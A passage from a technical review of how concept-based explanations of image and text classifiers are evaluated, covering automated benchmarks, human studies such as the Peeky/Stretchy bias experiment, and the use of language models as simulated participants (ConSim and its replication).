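How close these benchmarks come to testing an explanation of a decision depends on what the analyst changes and records:

| Test | What the analyst changes | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| Naming score, sparse probing, absorption, AxBench detection | Nothing | Whether features respond to the right texts |
| Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | Some features | Answers of a separately trained classifier |
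| Loss recovered | The whole activation | The language model's predictions |
| Unlearning, RAVEL, AxBench steering | Some features | The language model's answers |

The tests in the top row evaluate only the features. Loss recovered shows whether the features together preserve what the model needs, as ICE's fidelity score does for images. It does not show which features mattered for a given prediction.

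In spurious correlation removal, the analyst identifies features behind a biased answer and checks whether removing them corrects it. This test does involve a decision, but a small classifier that the analyst trained makes that decision, so the result doesn't show why the language model wrote anything.

RAVEL and steering both test effects on the language model's output. If changing some features turns the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", those features can control the answer. An explanation would also give each concept's contribution, such as 0.7 for the country and 0.2 for the language, but RAVEL doesn't score such weights. Steering is further from an explanation. Pushing a "baseball" feature far enough may make a model write about baseball, but when the model mentions baseball without steering, the cause may be something else. SURF scores the weights, and sparse autoencoders did comparatively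 well on it, but it doesn't cover language models that write text.

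## Experiments with people

The naming scores in the previous section come from language models that write and read descriptions of features. Experiments with people can test whether participants can tell what a concept stands for, and whether knowing this helps them understand or predict the model. The results so far are much better on the first question than on the second.

### Telling what a concept stands for

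Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on about 30 people. In one test, participants saw six pictures, five of the same concept and one that didn't belong, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

With scores this close to 100 per cent, the test can't distinguish a good concept from a very good one. It also checks only that five pictures resemble one another. A participant could spot a green door among the mostly white crops for "direction 217" in the wolf classifier without realising that the crops were supposed to show snow.

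In a second test, people chose which of two groups of pictures was more meaningful. One group showed a single concept and the other showed random pieces of images from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the two most common.

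For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These two readings lead to different expectations about the model. If the concept is a face, the model should no longer detect it when the face is hidden, but if it is a person, visible arms and legs might be enough.

The matching experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, was harder because all five candidate concepts came from the same class. Participants had to tell a dog's ear from its muzzle rather than just a dog from a wall. After five practice images, each person matched 15 more and described every candidate in one or two words. People scored 74.4 per cent with NMF concepts, which is lower than ACE's 99 per cent but more informative because the task was more difficult.

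Zhang and colleagues assume that people who can predict a model's output understand the model better. But in their "task prediction" experiment, participants predicted which concept the explanation method had highlighted, not the model's output. A method could therefore get a perfect score by finding concepts that are clear to people but unimportant to the model's output.

### The ConEx study

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used a similar task to compare their method, ConEx, with ACE and MCD. ConEx starts with words instead of activations. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a segmentation model searches for them in photographs. ConEx keeps the attributes that occur often enough and overlap enough with the object, then computes a concept direction for each.

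Fifty-eight people saw concepts from all three methods for five ImageNet classes. They matched highlighted concepts to candidates, said which candidates they recognised, and described those in one or two words. Elisha and colleagues compared the descriptions by computing the cosine similarity of their word vectors, which are similar for words used in similar contexts.

| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
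|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted concept matched correctly | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Candidates judged recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on all four measures, and its lead over each rival was statistically significant. For ACE, descriptions of the same concept were only slightly more similar than descriptions of different concepts (0.41 against 0.34, in the last two rows). The gap was much wider for ConEx (0.52 against 0.28). Descriptions of different concepts were most similar for MCD, which may be why people often matched its concepts wrongly even though they found most of them recognisable.

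The matching scores aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because participants could choose up to three of the five candidates. Someone who always chose three at random would include the right one 60 per cent of the time, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored answers with more than one choice. The study also left out ICE, which the paper includes in its automatic tests. This may have removed the strongest competing method, since ICE's factorisation had produced the most readable concepts in the earlier experiment.

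A larger problem is that ConEx starts with attributes that a language model associates with the class. People are likely to recognise these attributes, but a wolf classifier that relies on snow would probably get an explanation without snow, because the filter would discard background snow that hardly overlaps with the wolf. In a separate survey, people gave ConEx's concepts 8.5 out of 10 for how well they corresponded to the class. "Pointed muzzle" and "grey fur" would presumably also score highly for "wolf", whatever the classifier relied on.

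Elisha and colleagues suggest that faithfulness and comprehensibility go together, since ConEx also did best on concept insertion and deletion. The other two methods they compared don't fit this pattern. For the ResNet-50 used in the human study, MCD beat ACE on both insertion and deletion, yet people matched MCD's concepts correctly far less often than ACE's.

### Finding a planted bias

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) object that matching images to concepts can't measure what people learn about a model. They asked 240 people to identify which attributes a classifier relied on, and compared the answers with the attributes' known effects.

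The images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The main difference is that a Peeky has one pair of legs further in than a Stretchy does. In some images the legs are in between and don't settle which animal it is. Colour then provides a clue, because Peekies tend to be blue and Stretchies red. When the legs do identify the animal, Peekies are mostly made of cubes and Stretchies of rounder blocks, but shape provides no clue in the ambiguous images. Background colour and posture are unrelated to which animal is shown.

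Sixt and colleagues checked whether the trained network used these clues as planned by changing one attribute at a time and measuring how the output changed. Changing the legs reversed 41.7 per cent of predictions, compared with 7.1 per cent for colour and 3.9 per cent for shape. Changing the background reversed 2.6 per cent, but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

They randomly assigned 80 people to each of three kinds of explanation:

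- The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". It contained no explanation beyond the predictions themselves.
- The concept group saw five automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by images with the relevant region highlighted. Sixt and colleagues adapted the method from ICE.
- The counterfactual group saw rows of generated images that changed gradually as the network's output moved from one animal to the other.

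All participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. Guessing would be right half the time. After exclusions, 192 participants remained.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Baseline | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100.0% |
| Colour of the animal | Relevant | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
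| Shape of the blocks | Relevant | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

The baseline group did far better than the concept group, with an effect size of r = 0.778 (researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large). The baseline and counterfactual groups did not differ significantly (r = 0.091), although the counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias.

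The concept group did worse than guessing. Someone who always answered "relevant" would have scored 60 per cent, and someone who always answered "irrelevant" 40 per cent. Four in five people in the concept group thought the background mattered, and more than half thought the legs did not. The concepts therefore seem to have misled people.

The exclusion of some participants can't explain why the concept group scored lower than the baseline group. Sixt and colleagues removed 21 people from the concept group and nine from the baseline group, mainly because their written answers suggested a serious misunderstanding. Even if all 21 had answered every question correctly and all nine had answered every question wrongly, including them would have given averages of about 50 per cent for the concept group and 72 per cent for the baseline group.

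### Why the concepts misled people

The written answers suggest that the highlighting was part of the problem. An animal's colour, shape and leg position occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of these matters. One participant expected only the legs and part of the spine to be highlighted if the legs were relevant, and concluded that they weren't because the highlighted region always included the whole animal. Concepts are supposed to resolve this ambiguity, which heatmaps also have, by naming the property, but an unnamed concept shown as a highlighted region doesn't resolve it.

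The concepts also contained little information about the output. Sixt and colleagues extracted ten concepts and kept the five that correlated best with the network's output, but the strongest correlation was only 0.34, which means that concept accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the output. Even a person who understood all five perfectly could have learned little about the network from them.

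It is unclear how far the result applies to ICE itself, because Sixt and colleagues changed the method. Their network's activations included negative numbers, so they replaced the non-negative factorisation with one that allows negative values. PCA, which also allows negative values, produced the least readable concepts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Sixt and colleagues also took the concepts from a middle layer, while Zhang and colleagues recommend the last one. The original version of ICE might have done better, particularly on a network without negative activations.

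Sixt and colleagues also made the dataset difficult on purpose. They chose overlapping attributes because they expected existing methods to struggle with them, and they predicted before the study that the concept group would do worse than the baseline. They argue that real images pose the same problem, since attributes such as race and gender occupy the same parts of a face. This is a good reason to take the result seriously for such images, but concepts in separate regions, such as "dirt" and "ski pants", should cause less confusion.

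People also made mistakes that had little to do with the explanation. Some expected a relevant attribute to separate the two animals perfectly, and one person in the baseline group dismissed colour because both animals came in both colours. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. People may therefore find it hard to accept that a concept with a modest effect is relevant, even when an explanation shows it correctly.

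### Eight concepts or thirty-two

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a different form of explanation, a list of named concepts with weights. The weights of the concepts that are present add up to the score for the class. They explained one prediction of "bedroom" with 37 concepts, starting with "bed" at +4.2 and "coffee table" at −1.5 and ending with "flower" at −0.1.

One study divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, participants in these groups ticked the concepts they could see, and the computer updated the scores of four possible classes. Participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class that the model had assigned to that class.

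| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, so both concepts and examples were informative. Concepts took longer and seem to have helped at most slightly more than examples. If the groups were of equal size, the 4.8-point difference between eight concepts and examples has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −9 to +18 points. The study therefore found no clear advantage for concepts, but it can't rule one out.

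The last column also measures something different for the concept groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated those groups' percentages from the concepts people ticked, taking the class with the highest resulting score as each person's answer, whereas people in the example group chose a class themselves. The study used only photographs for which the explanation gave the model's answer when the labels were correct. Anyone who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would therefore have scored 100 per cent, so the error rate of roughly 35 per cent came from people disagreeing with the labels about what was in the picture.

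The result is still useful, because an explanation that works with perfect labels may work much less well for a person looking at a photograph. But it doesn't show whether people could predict the model's outputs after the explanation was taken away, as a simulatability test would.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from these results and a further question that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. Performance alone doesn't support this limit, because recognition fell steadily from 8 to 32 concepts, with no sudden drop, and the share of correct predictions hardly changed. The weights may explain why predictions were so little affected. Overlooking the flower in the bedroom would change the score by only 0.1, while overlooking the bed would change it by 4.2.

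Nobody performed the task with more than 32 concepts. The limit comes mainly from the further question, in which people saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation would account for with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the number they preferred. Twelve per cent chose 4, 28 per cent chose 8, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and only 6 per cent chose 64.

By these figures, 73 per cent of participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, so their answers could also support a limit of 16. The answers also depend on the trade-off people saw. If 64 concepts had accounted for far more predictions than 32, more people might have chosen 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that developers looking for faults in a model may tolerate longer explanations than the crowd workers in the study.

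The finding is still a good reason to avoid showing people long lists of concepts. Some of the methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined use hundreds of concepts, and the bird model described earlier uses 112. But for a single prediction, an interface could show the few concepts that contributed most and let the reader ask for more. The study didn't test such an interface, because participants had to judge every concept on the list.

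### What people learned from heatmaps

Researchers often justify concept explanations by pointing to the failure of heatmaps, and they commonly cite an experiment in *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017). In that experiment, 50 people looked at heatmaps for the captioned photographs described earlier and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network.

The heatmaps came from two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and from two networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random captions. Each person saw heatmaps from only one network. In each of six tasks, they looked at four photographs and the matching heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were.

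People shown heatmaps identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. With 300 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 58 per cent, so the heatmaps can't have helped much in this task. People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In their 2022 overview, Yeh and colleagues write that participants who saw TCAV scores instead of heatmaps almost always identified what the model relied on. The original paper doesn't report this result. Kim and colleagues showed participants only heatmaps, and they compared the TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions, which required no participants. Kim is an author of both papers, so the claim may come from unpublished data.

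Even if people had seen TCAV scores, near-perfect answers would have shown little about whether they understood the model. A participant who sees "picture: 0.9, caption: 0.2" only has to pick the larger number, and will be right whenever the TCAV scores are right. The experiment would therefore test whether people can read the scores.

Other studies of heatmaps have had mixed results. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which people predicted a network's answers with low accuracy. They also cite studies in which explanations helped people find biases, though mostly with heatmaps and a single simple bias, such as reliance on an image's background. A heatmap can reveal that kind of bias because the background and the object occupy different pixels.

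None of the experiments described here gave heatmaps to one group and concepts to another, then tested how well both groups understood the same model. Sixt and colleagues compared concepts with predictions and counterfactuals, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared them with examples, and Elisha and colleagues compared three concept methods with one another. Together, the experiments provide some evidence that heatmaps can fail, but none that concepts succeed in those cases.

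### What the comparison group sees

The most important design choice in these experiments is what the comparison group sees. Sixt and colleagues found that people given counterfactuals were right 84.5 per cent of the time, but a baseline group who saw only images and predictions did almost as well. Without that group, they could have reported the 84.5 per cent as a success.

However, the concept group in that study saw concepts instead of the sorted grid, whereas someone who uses a model in practice can usually see both its predictions and any explanation. The experiment shows that these concepts were a poor substitute for predictions. Testing whether they added anything to predictions would have required a fourth group that saw both.

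The heatmap experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear how well people would have done with only the photographs and predictions. This matters less in this case because the result was close to guessing. If people had scored 70 per cent, nobody could have said how much the heatmaps had helped.

Small groups are another common weakness. The comparison between eight concepts and example images would need about 465 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on 125 people, so at the same rate two groups of that size would cost about $6,000. Sixt and colleagues spent around £5,000 in total, including pilot studies, and estimate that comparing one new kind of explanation with their baseline would cost about £1,400. These costs may deter a student, but they do little to explain why so few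 papers include a user study.

### Which questions have a right answer

Researchers could mark answers to most of these tasks as right or wrong. The correct answers came from the explanation method in the matching tests, but from changing the images and observing the model in the bias experiment. Only the second kind of task could therefore reveal that an explanation had misled people about the model.

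Even in the study by Sixt and colleagues, the correct answer depended on a judgment. Changing the shape of the blocks reversed 3.9 per cent of predictions, and bending the animal reversed 3.6 per cent. The researchers counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because changing the shape pushed the output in a fairly consistent direction and bending did not. This is sensible, but a participant who noticed that posture sometimes changed the prediction and called it relevant was not simply wrong.

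Questions about opinion have no such check. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so asking about fitness for use would have revealed little about what they understood. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research by Sunnie Kim, Elizabeth Watkins and colleagues (2023) in which people preferred concept explanations to heatmaps and examples because concept explanations resemble human reasoning. That preference could make people more willing to read an explanation, but in Ramaswamy and colleagues' own experiment, concepts were not clearly better than examples at helping people predict the model's output.

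### Crowd workers and experts

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, often recruited online. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average. The researchers don't expect expertise to affect how well people recognise objects in photographs. This is plausible for everyday objects such as sofas and bathtubs, but not for medical features such as irregular streaks in a photograph of a skin lesion.

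Sixt and colleagues avoided the question of expertise by inventing animals. Participants could learn to tell them apart within minutes and had no prior beliefs about which attributes should matter. A zoologist judging a wolf classifier would have such beliefs, which could help her notice a strange explanation or lead her to reject a faithful one because it includes snow.

Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and discussed the results with one doctor. For the mild grade, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe stage. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate, which fits this result. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give less weight to this sign when it assigns the mild grade.

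This is closer to real use than the experiments with crowd workers, because the explanation pointed an expert to a possible cause of a known error. But it involved only one doctor and no comparison, and she already knew the network's mistakes. An experiment would need to test whether doctors with TCAV scores find such faults more often than doctors who see only the photographs and the network's grades.

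## Language models in the place of human participants

Experiments with people are slow and usually small, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Some have written programs that score how readable a concept is. Others give the explanation to a language model and test the model instead of a person. Either substitute is useful only if its results track those from people, which few researchers have checked.

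### Readability as coherence

People can usually tell what a concept stands for if the words that activate it most have something in common. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Meng Li, Haoran Jin and colleagues based a score on this observation. Their program runs text through a language model and finds the tokens that activate a concept most. It then removes the surrounding words one at a time to find those that affect the activation most, and measures how similar the selected words are. A second version measures the similarity of the tokens that the model becomes most likely to write when the concept is highly active.

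One concept from a sparse autoencoder, for example, responded to "north", "west" and "southern". It made the model more likely to output "bound", "ward" and "ampton", which complete words such as "northbound" and "Northampton".

Li and colleagues compared four measures of similarity. Two of them count how often words appear together. For words a and b, the one called UCI is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

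where P(a) is the probability that a passage contains a, and P(a, b) the probability that it contains both. Suppose "north" and "south" each appear in 1 per cent of passages, and 0.01 per cent contain both. The fraction is then 1 and the score is 0, the same as for two unrelated words. Passages often mention only one direction, and UCI ranked this concept 172nd out of 200. The other two measures compare embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Cosine similarity between embeddings ranked the same concept first.

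### Testing the measures

To choose between such measures, Li and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the theory of psychological tests. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. They applied both to measures of readability and faithfulness.

For the first test of reliability, they scored the same concepts twice and correlated the two sets of scores. If each score is a true value plus random noise, the expected correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true values. They required a correlation of at least 0.9, so noise could make up no more than a tenth of the variance. Most of the measures passed automatically because they are fixed calculations that always return the same number. An irrelevant fixed calculation, such as the length of a concept's first word, would also pass.

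The second test measured whether different batches of text give consistent results. It uses Cronbach's alpha,

α = J/(J − 1) · (1 − sum of the batch variances / variance of the total),

where J is the number of batches and the total is the sum of a concept's scores over all of them. Li and colleagues again required 0.9. They used ten batches, and with ten, alpha reaches 0.9 when the scores from any two batches correlate at only about 0.47 (if the batches have equal variances). Failing this test is therefore a bad sign.

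Four measures failed one of the two tests:

| Measure | What it scores | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | Readability: how well GPT-4 predicts a concept's activations from a description it wrote | Scores changed on repetition |
| UCI | Readability: how often words appear together, compared with chance | Scores varied between batches |
| UMass | Readability: how often one word appears, given the other | Scores varied between batches |
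| GRAD-Loss | Faithfulness: how the model's loss responds to a tiny step along the concept | Scores varied between batches |

LLM-Score is an earlier relative of the naming scores used for sparse autoencoders. Its failure is consistent with Chanin's audit, in which SAEBench's naming score changed little on repetition. SAEBench averages over many features, which cancels out much of the noise, so its score can be stable even if naming scores are a poor guide to individual concepts.

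As a test of validity, three people rated the readability of the 200 concepts from 1 to 5. On the input side, the average Kendall correlation between raters was 0.77, so two raters agreed on the order of about 88 per cent of pairs of concepts, ignoring ties. The embedding measure had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, or agreement on about 78 per cent of pairs, and LLM-Score had a correlation of 0.54.

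Li and colleagues recommend the embedding measure as a cheap substitute for human ratings in large evaluations, and say that it correlates with those ratings more closely than LLM-Score does. On the input side, however, the two are nearly equal, and LLM-Score is slightly ahead on another kind of correlation (0.70 against 0.68). Cost is the stronger argument for the embedding measure, since LLM-Score cost about $1 per concept.

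The agreement with people may also come partly from the instructions. The raters saw the 20 words with the greatest influence on each concept and were told to consider whether the words shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form, which is close to what the program calculates. They didn't have to predict which new texts would activate the concept, so a rater could give "north, west, southern" full marks without knowing whether the concept also responds to "left" or "upstream". Most of the ratings are also for a single layer of a very small model, Pythia-70M.

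### The three phases of ConSim

A readability score covers one concept at a time, but a reader has to combine several concepts and their weights. With ConSim, Poché and colleagues test the whole explanation through simulatability, using a language model (the simulator) to predict a text classifier's answers. In their published example, the classifier sorts short biographies into ten occupations.

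1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives the list of occupations and an explanation of the classifier as a whole. This gives the five words that activate each concept most, and the concepts that matter for each occupation. "Dentist", for instance, depends on one concept with the words "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth" and another with "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india".
2. In the learning phase, the simulator sees 20 biographies with the classifier's answers. Some versions add the concepts that contributed to each answer, and others leave this phase out.
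3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new biographies, without seeing any explanations of them.

The score is the share of the simulator's predictions that match the classifier's. The second concept for "dentist" suggests that the classifier associates Indian names and places with dentistry, which nobody would guess from the task. A simulator that used this information could predict some of the classifier's mistakes. But one of the published test items is about a Dr Kumar who practises at a dental clinic, and the simulator answered "dentist", as it probably would have without any explanation.

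If a classifier is right on 90 per cent of an ordinary sample of texts, a simulator could score 0.9 at predicting its outputs just by knowing the correct answers. Poché and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing texts so that the classifier misclassified about half of them.

They used four datasets (the biographies, two sets of film reviews and a set of tweets labelled by emotion) and five classifiers. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, they ran 24,560 settings according to the main text, or 23,360 according to an appendix. The settings differed in the concept method, the number of concepts, the prompt and other details. The run cost about $7, a tiny fraction of what Sixt and colleagues spent on their experiment with people.

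### How the concept methods ranked

Scores from different settings aren't comparable, since it is harder to predict which of ten occupations someone has than which of two kinds a review is. Poché and colleagues therefore compared methods only within a setting and counted wins, scoring a tie as half a win. A method's rank depends on how many rivals it beats or ties in at least half of the comparisons.

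Ranking methods by their number of wins doesn't account for the size of each win. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.05 in six settings and loses by 0.30 in the other four. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and ranks higher, although its average score is 0.09 lower. Poché and colleagues also report average differences, most of which were statistically significant.

The table gives the ranks with GPT-4o-mini. Two methods are new here. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose amounts vary independently, and singular value decomposition (SVD) resembles PCA but doesn't subtract the average first.

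| What the simulator saw | All settings | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF concepts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder concepts | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA concepts | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons as concepts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA concepts | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD concepts | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

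NMF came first on every dataset. It requires activations without negative values, so Poché and colleagues had to adapt and retrain two of the classifiers to use it. SVD did well on several computed metrics but came last here, scoring worse than giving no explanation. PCA had shown much the same contrast in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. This indirectly supports ConSim's ranking, although Zhang and colleagues' participants didn't predict a model's answers.

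The results for film reviews are less encouraging. On IMDB, only NMF ranked above giving no explanation. Single neurons did surprisingly well, given that researchers usually consider them unreadable.

Two Gemini models, tested in fewer settings, produced similar rankings. This agreement shows that the ranking isn't peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, but language models may share tendencies that people don't have. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

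They also noticed that explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator was given the real class names, and suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. In other settings, where they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

### High scores without an explanation

In September 2026, Poché and Fanny Jourdan, another of ConSim's authors, published a replication with seven new co-authors, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. It used new classifiers, six datasets and a different main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The broad ranking held. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a version of matrix factorisation did better than no explanation, while PCA and SVD were near the bottom. The sparse autoencoder now came first. But the replication didn't retest NMF, ConSim's winner, because the new classifiers had negative activations,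 which required a different variant of the method.

The more important result comes from a prompt that contained only the task and the class names. The simulator saw no explanations and none of the classifier's answers, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since half of the texts are ones the classifier got wrong,

score = ½ × (agreement where the classifier is right) + ½ × (agreement where it is wrong).

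A simulator that always gives the true label agrees with the classifier on the half of the examples the classifier gets right and on none of the half it gets wrong, so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct answer. If it matches only 90 per cent of the correct answers, it must reproduce at least half of the errors.

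The simulator had no information about this classifier, so the two must have tended to make the same mistakes. For instance, if a surgeon's biography mentions only a hospital and a medical degree, both might predict "physician". The replication used groups of occupations that the classifier often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, which may make shared mistakes more likely. A score of 0.7 may therefore reflect only similarities in how the two models process text, not the simulator's understanding of the classifier.

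On the IMDB reviews, however, the simulators labelled each review by its content instead of imitating the classifier. Without examples of the classifier's answers, they gave the true label more than 90 per cent of the time. They agreed with the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, whether or not the prompt included examples or explanations.

The replication also tested word attributions and written justifications, and added three more simulators. Concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators, and attributions and justifications helped less or not at all. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. Explicitly telling Qwen to imitate another classifier, even where Qwen disagreed with it, generally lowered Qwen's scores.

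The content of an explanation could make little difference to its score. For the group of dentist, physician and surgeon, the sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The main SVD concept shown for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and was marked as evidence against that occupation. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

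Under the replication's shortcut hypothesis, a simulator's predictions depend mainly on what it already knows about the task. The clearest gains from explanations came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less.

The paper notes that these results don't prove that explanations go unused. Some of the small gains were statistically significant, so the explanations must have conveyed some information. They may also have contained little information that the simulator didn't already have. Predictions under different prompts agreed 77 to 90 per cent of the time, but a simulator that used every explanation would also give the same answers on easy texts under each prompt. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering, so stronger models may make better use of an explanation.

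### Explanations that give away the class name

Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from answering "surgeon" directly, but the simulator then has to infer what "Class_0" means. An explanation can help it do this without describing how the classifier works.

To demonstrate this, the replication added a baseline that uses the classes themselves as concepts, so that Class_0 is explained by the concept "surgeon". This is useless when the class names are visible, and the average score was only 0.002 higher than with no explanation. When the names were hidden, the baseline merely translated labels such as "Class_0", yet it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder, the best real method.

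Real concepts can also reveal the class. In ConSim's example, the words for one of the dentist concepts include "dentist". NMF may therefore rank high partly because its word lists name the classes clearly. The same effect could help explain why lists of activating words did better than labels suggested by a language model in both papers, though neither paper tested this. Removing the class names from the lists wouldn't solve the problem, because a word like "teeth" reveals the class almost as well.

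The hidden-name test still has some value, but an explanation should have to beat the class-naming baseline. It can do so only if the test includes texts on which the classifier departs from the ordinary meaning of the class. For example, if the classifier labeled an Indian physician's biography "dentist", the concept with "patel" and "delhi" could help a simulator predict the error, while the word "dentist" could not.

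### What the replication recommends

The replication recommends including a baseline that leaks the labels and testing several simulators, preferably the more capable ones, with results reported separately for each. It also recommends running enough repetitions to get stable estimates and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

Two of its other recommendations have drawbacks, one of which is to include more of the classifier's errors. If 80 per cent of the texts are errors, a simulator that always gives the true label scores only 0.2. But in a task with two classes, a simulator that always gives the wrong label would score 0.8, and it could learn to do this from the examples without learning anything about concepts. Using tasks with more classes, or choosing errors for which competing explanations predict different answers, would avoid this.

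The other is to use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from memory. Explanations should matter more on these tasks, but the simulator may also behave less like a person, which would make its results harder to apply to people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot stand in for people in situations that go too far beyond their training data.

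### How closely simulators follow people

Poché and colleagues rely mainly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) for evidence that simulators resemble people. That paper repeated an earlier experiment with seven language models as the participants. An app decided whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe, and explained its decision with either a cause or a counterfactual ("what if"). Participants rated the explanations and predicted the app's decisions in new cases. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers. This was a single experiment and did not include concept explanations, so it provides little support for a ranking of concept methods.

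A more direct comparison is less favourable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, with or without its explanation. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

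Language models given the same kind of task gained 15 to 32 percentage points on average. They answered a larger set of questions about three models, so their gains aren't strictly comparable with people's. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time, when random answers would agree half the time. If the same is true of concept explanations, using language models in place of people could lead researchers to greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

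In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately. They present this as a case study of the difficulties, not as a general judgment on simulated participants.

### Uses that don't depend on replacing people

Simulators are still useful for preparing an experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) treats language models as a way to pilot a study before people take part, and warns that a pilot based on a misread question will predict the results of the misread question. A ConSim run can show that a test is too easy, that word lists reveal the classes or that a prompt is confusing. It can also narrow a long list of methods to a few worth testing on people. Dropping SVD seems reasonable, because it ranked poorly with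 several simulators and PCA, a similar method, did badly with people.

Similarly, when a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, a researcher can use the embedding score to set aside features whose most activating words have nothing in common, then ask people about the rest. This will exclude some good concepts, so people should also rate a random sample of the rejected features.

### A check against real participants

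A proper check would give people and simulators the same explanations and texts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a preregistered experiment on leadership with a comparable design. The same people led teams of AI agents and teams of humans, and their results in the two settings correlated at 0.81. A study of concept explanations would measure how much each explanation method improves accuracy for people and for simulators, then correlate the two improvements across methods. Similar overall accuracy isn't enough, since both groups could reach it by classifying the texts themselves, without using the explanations.

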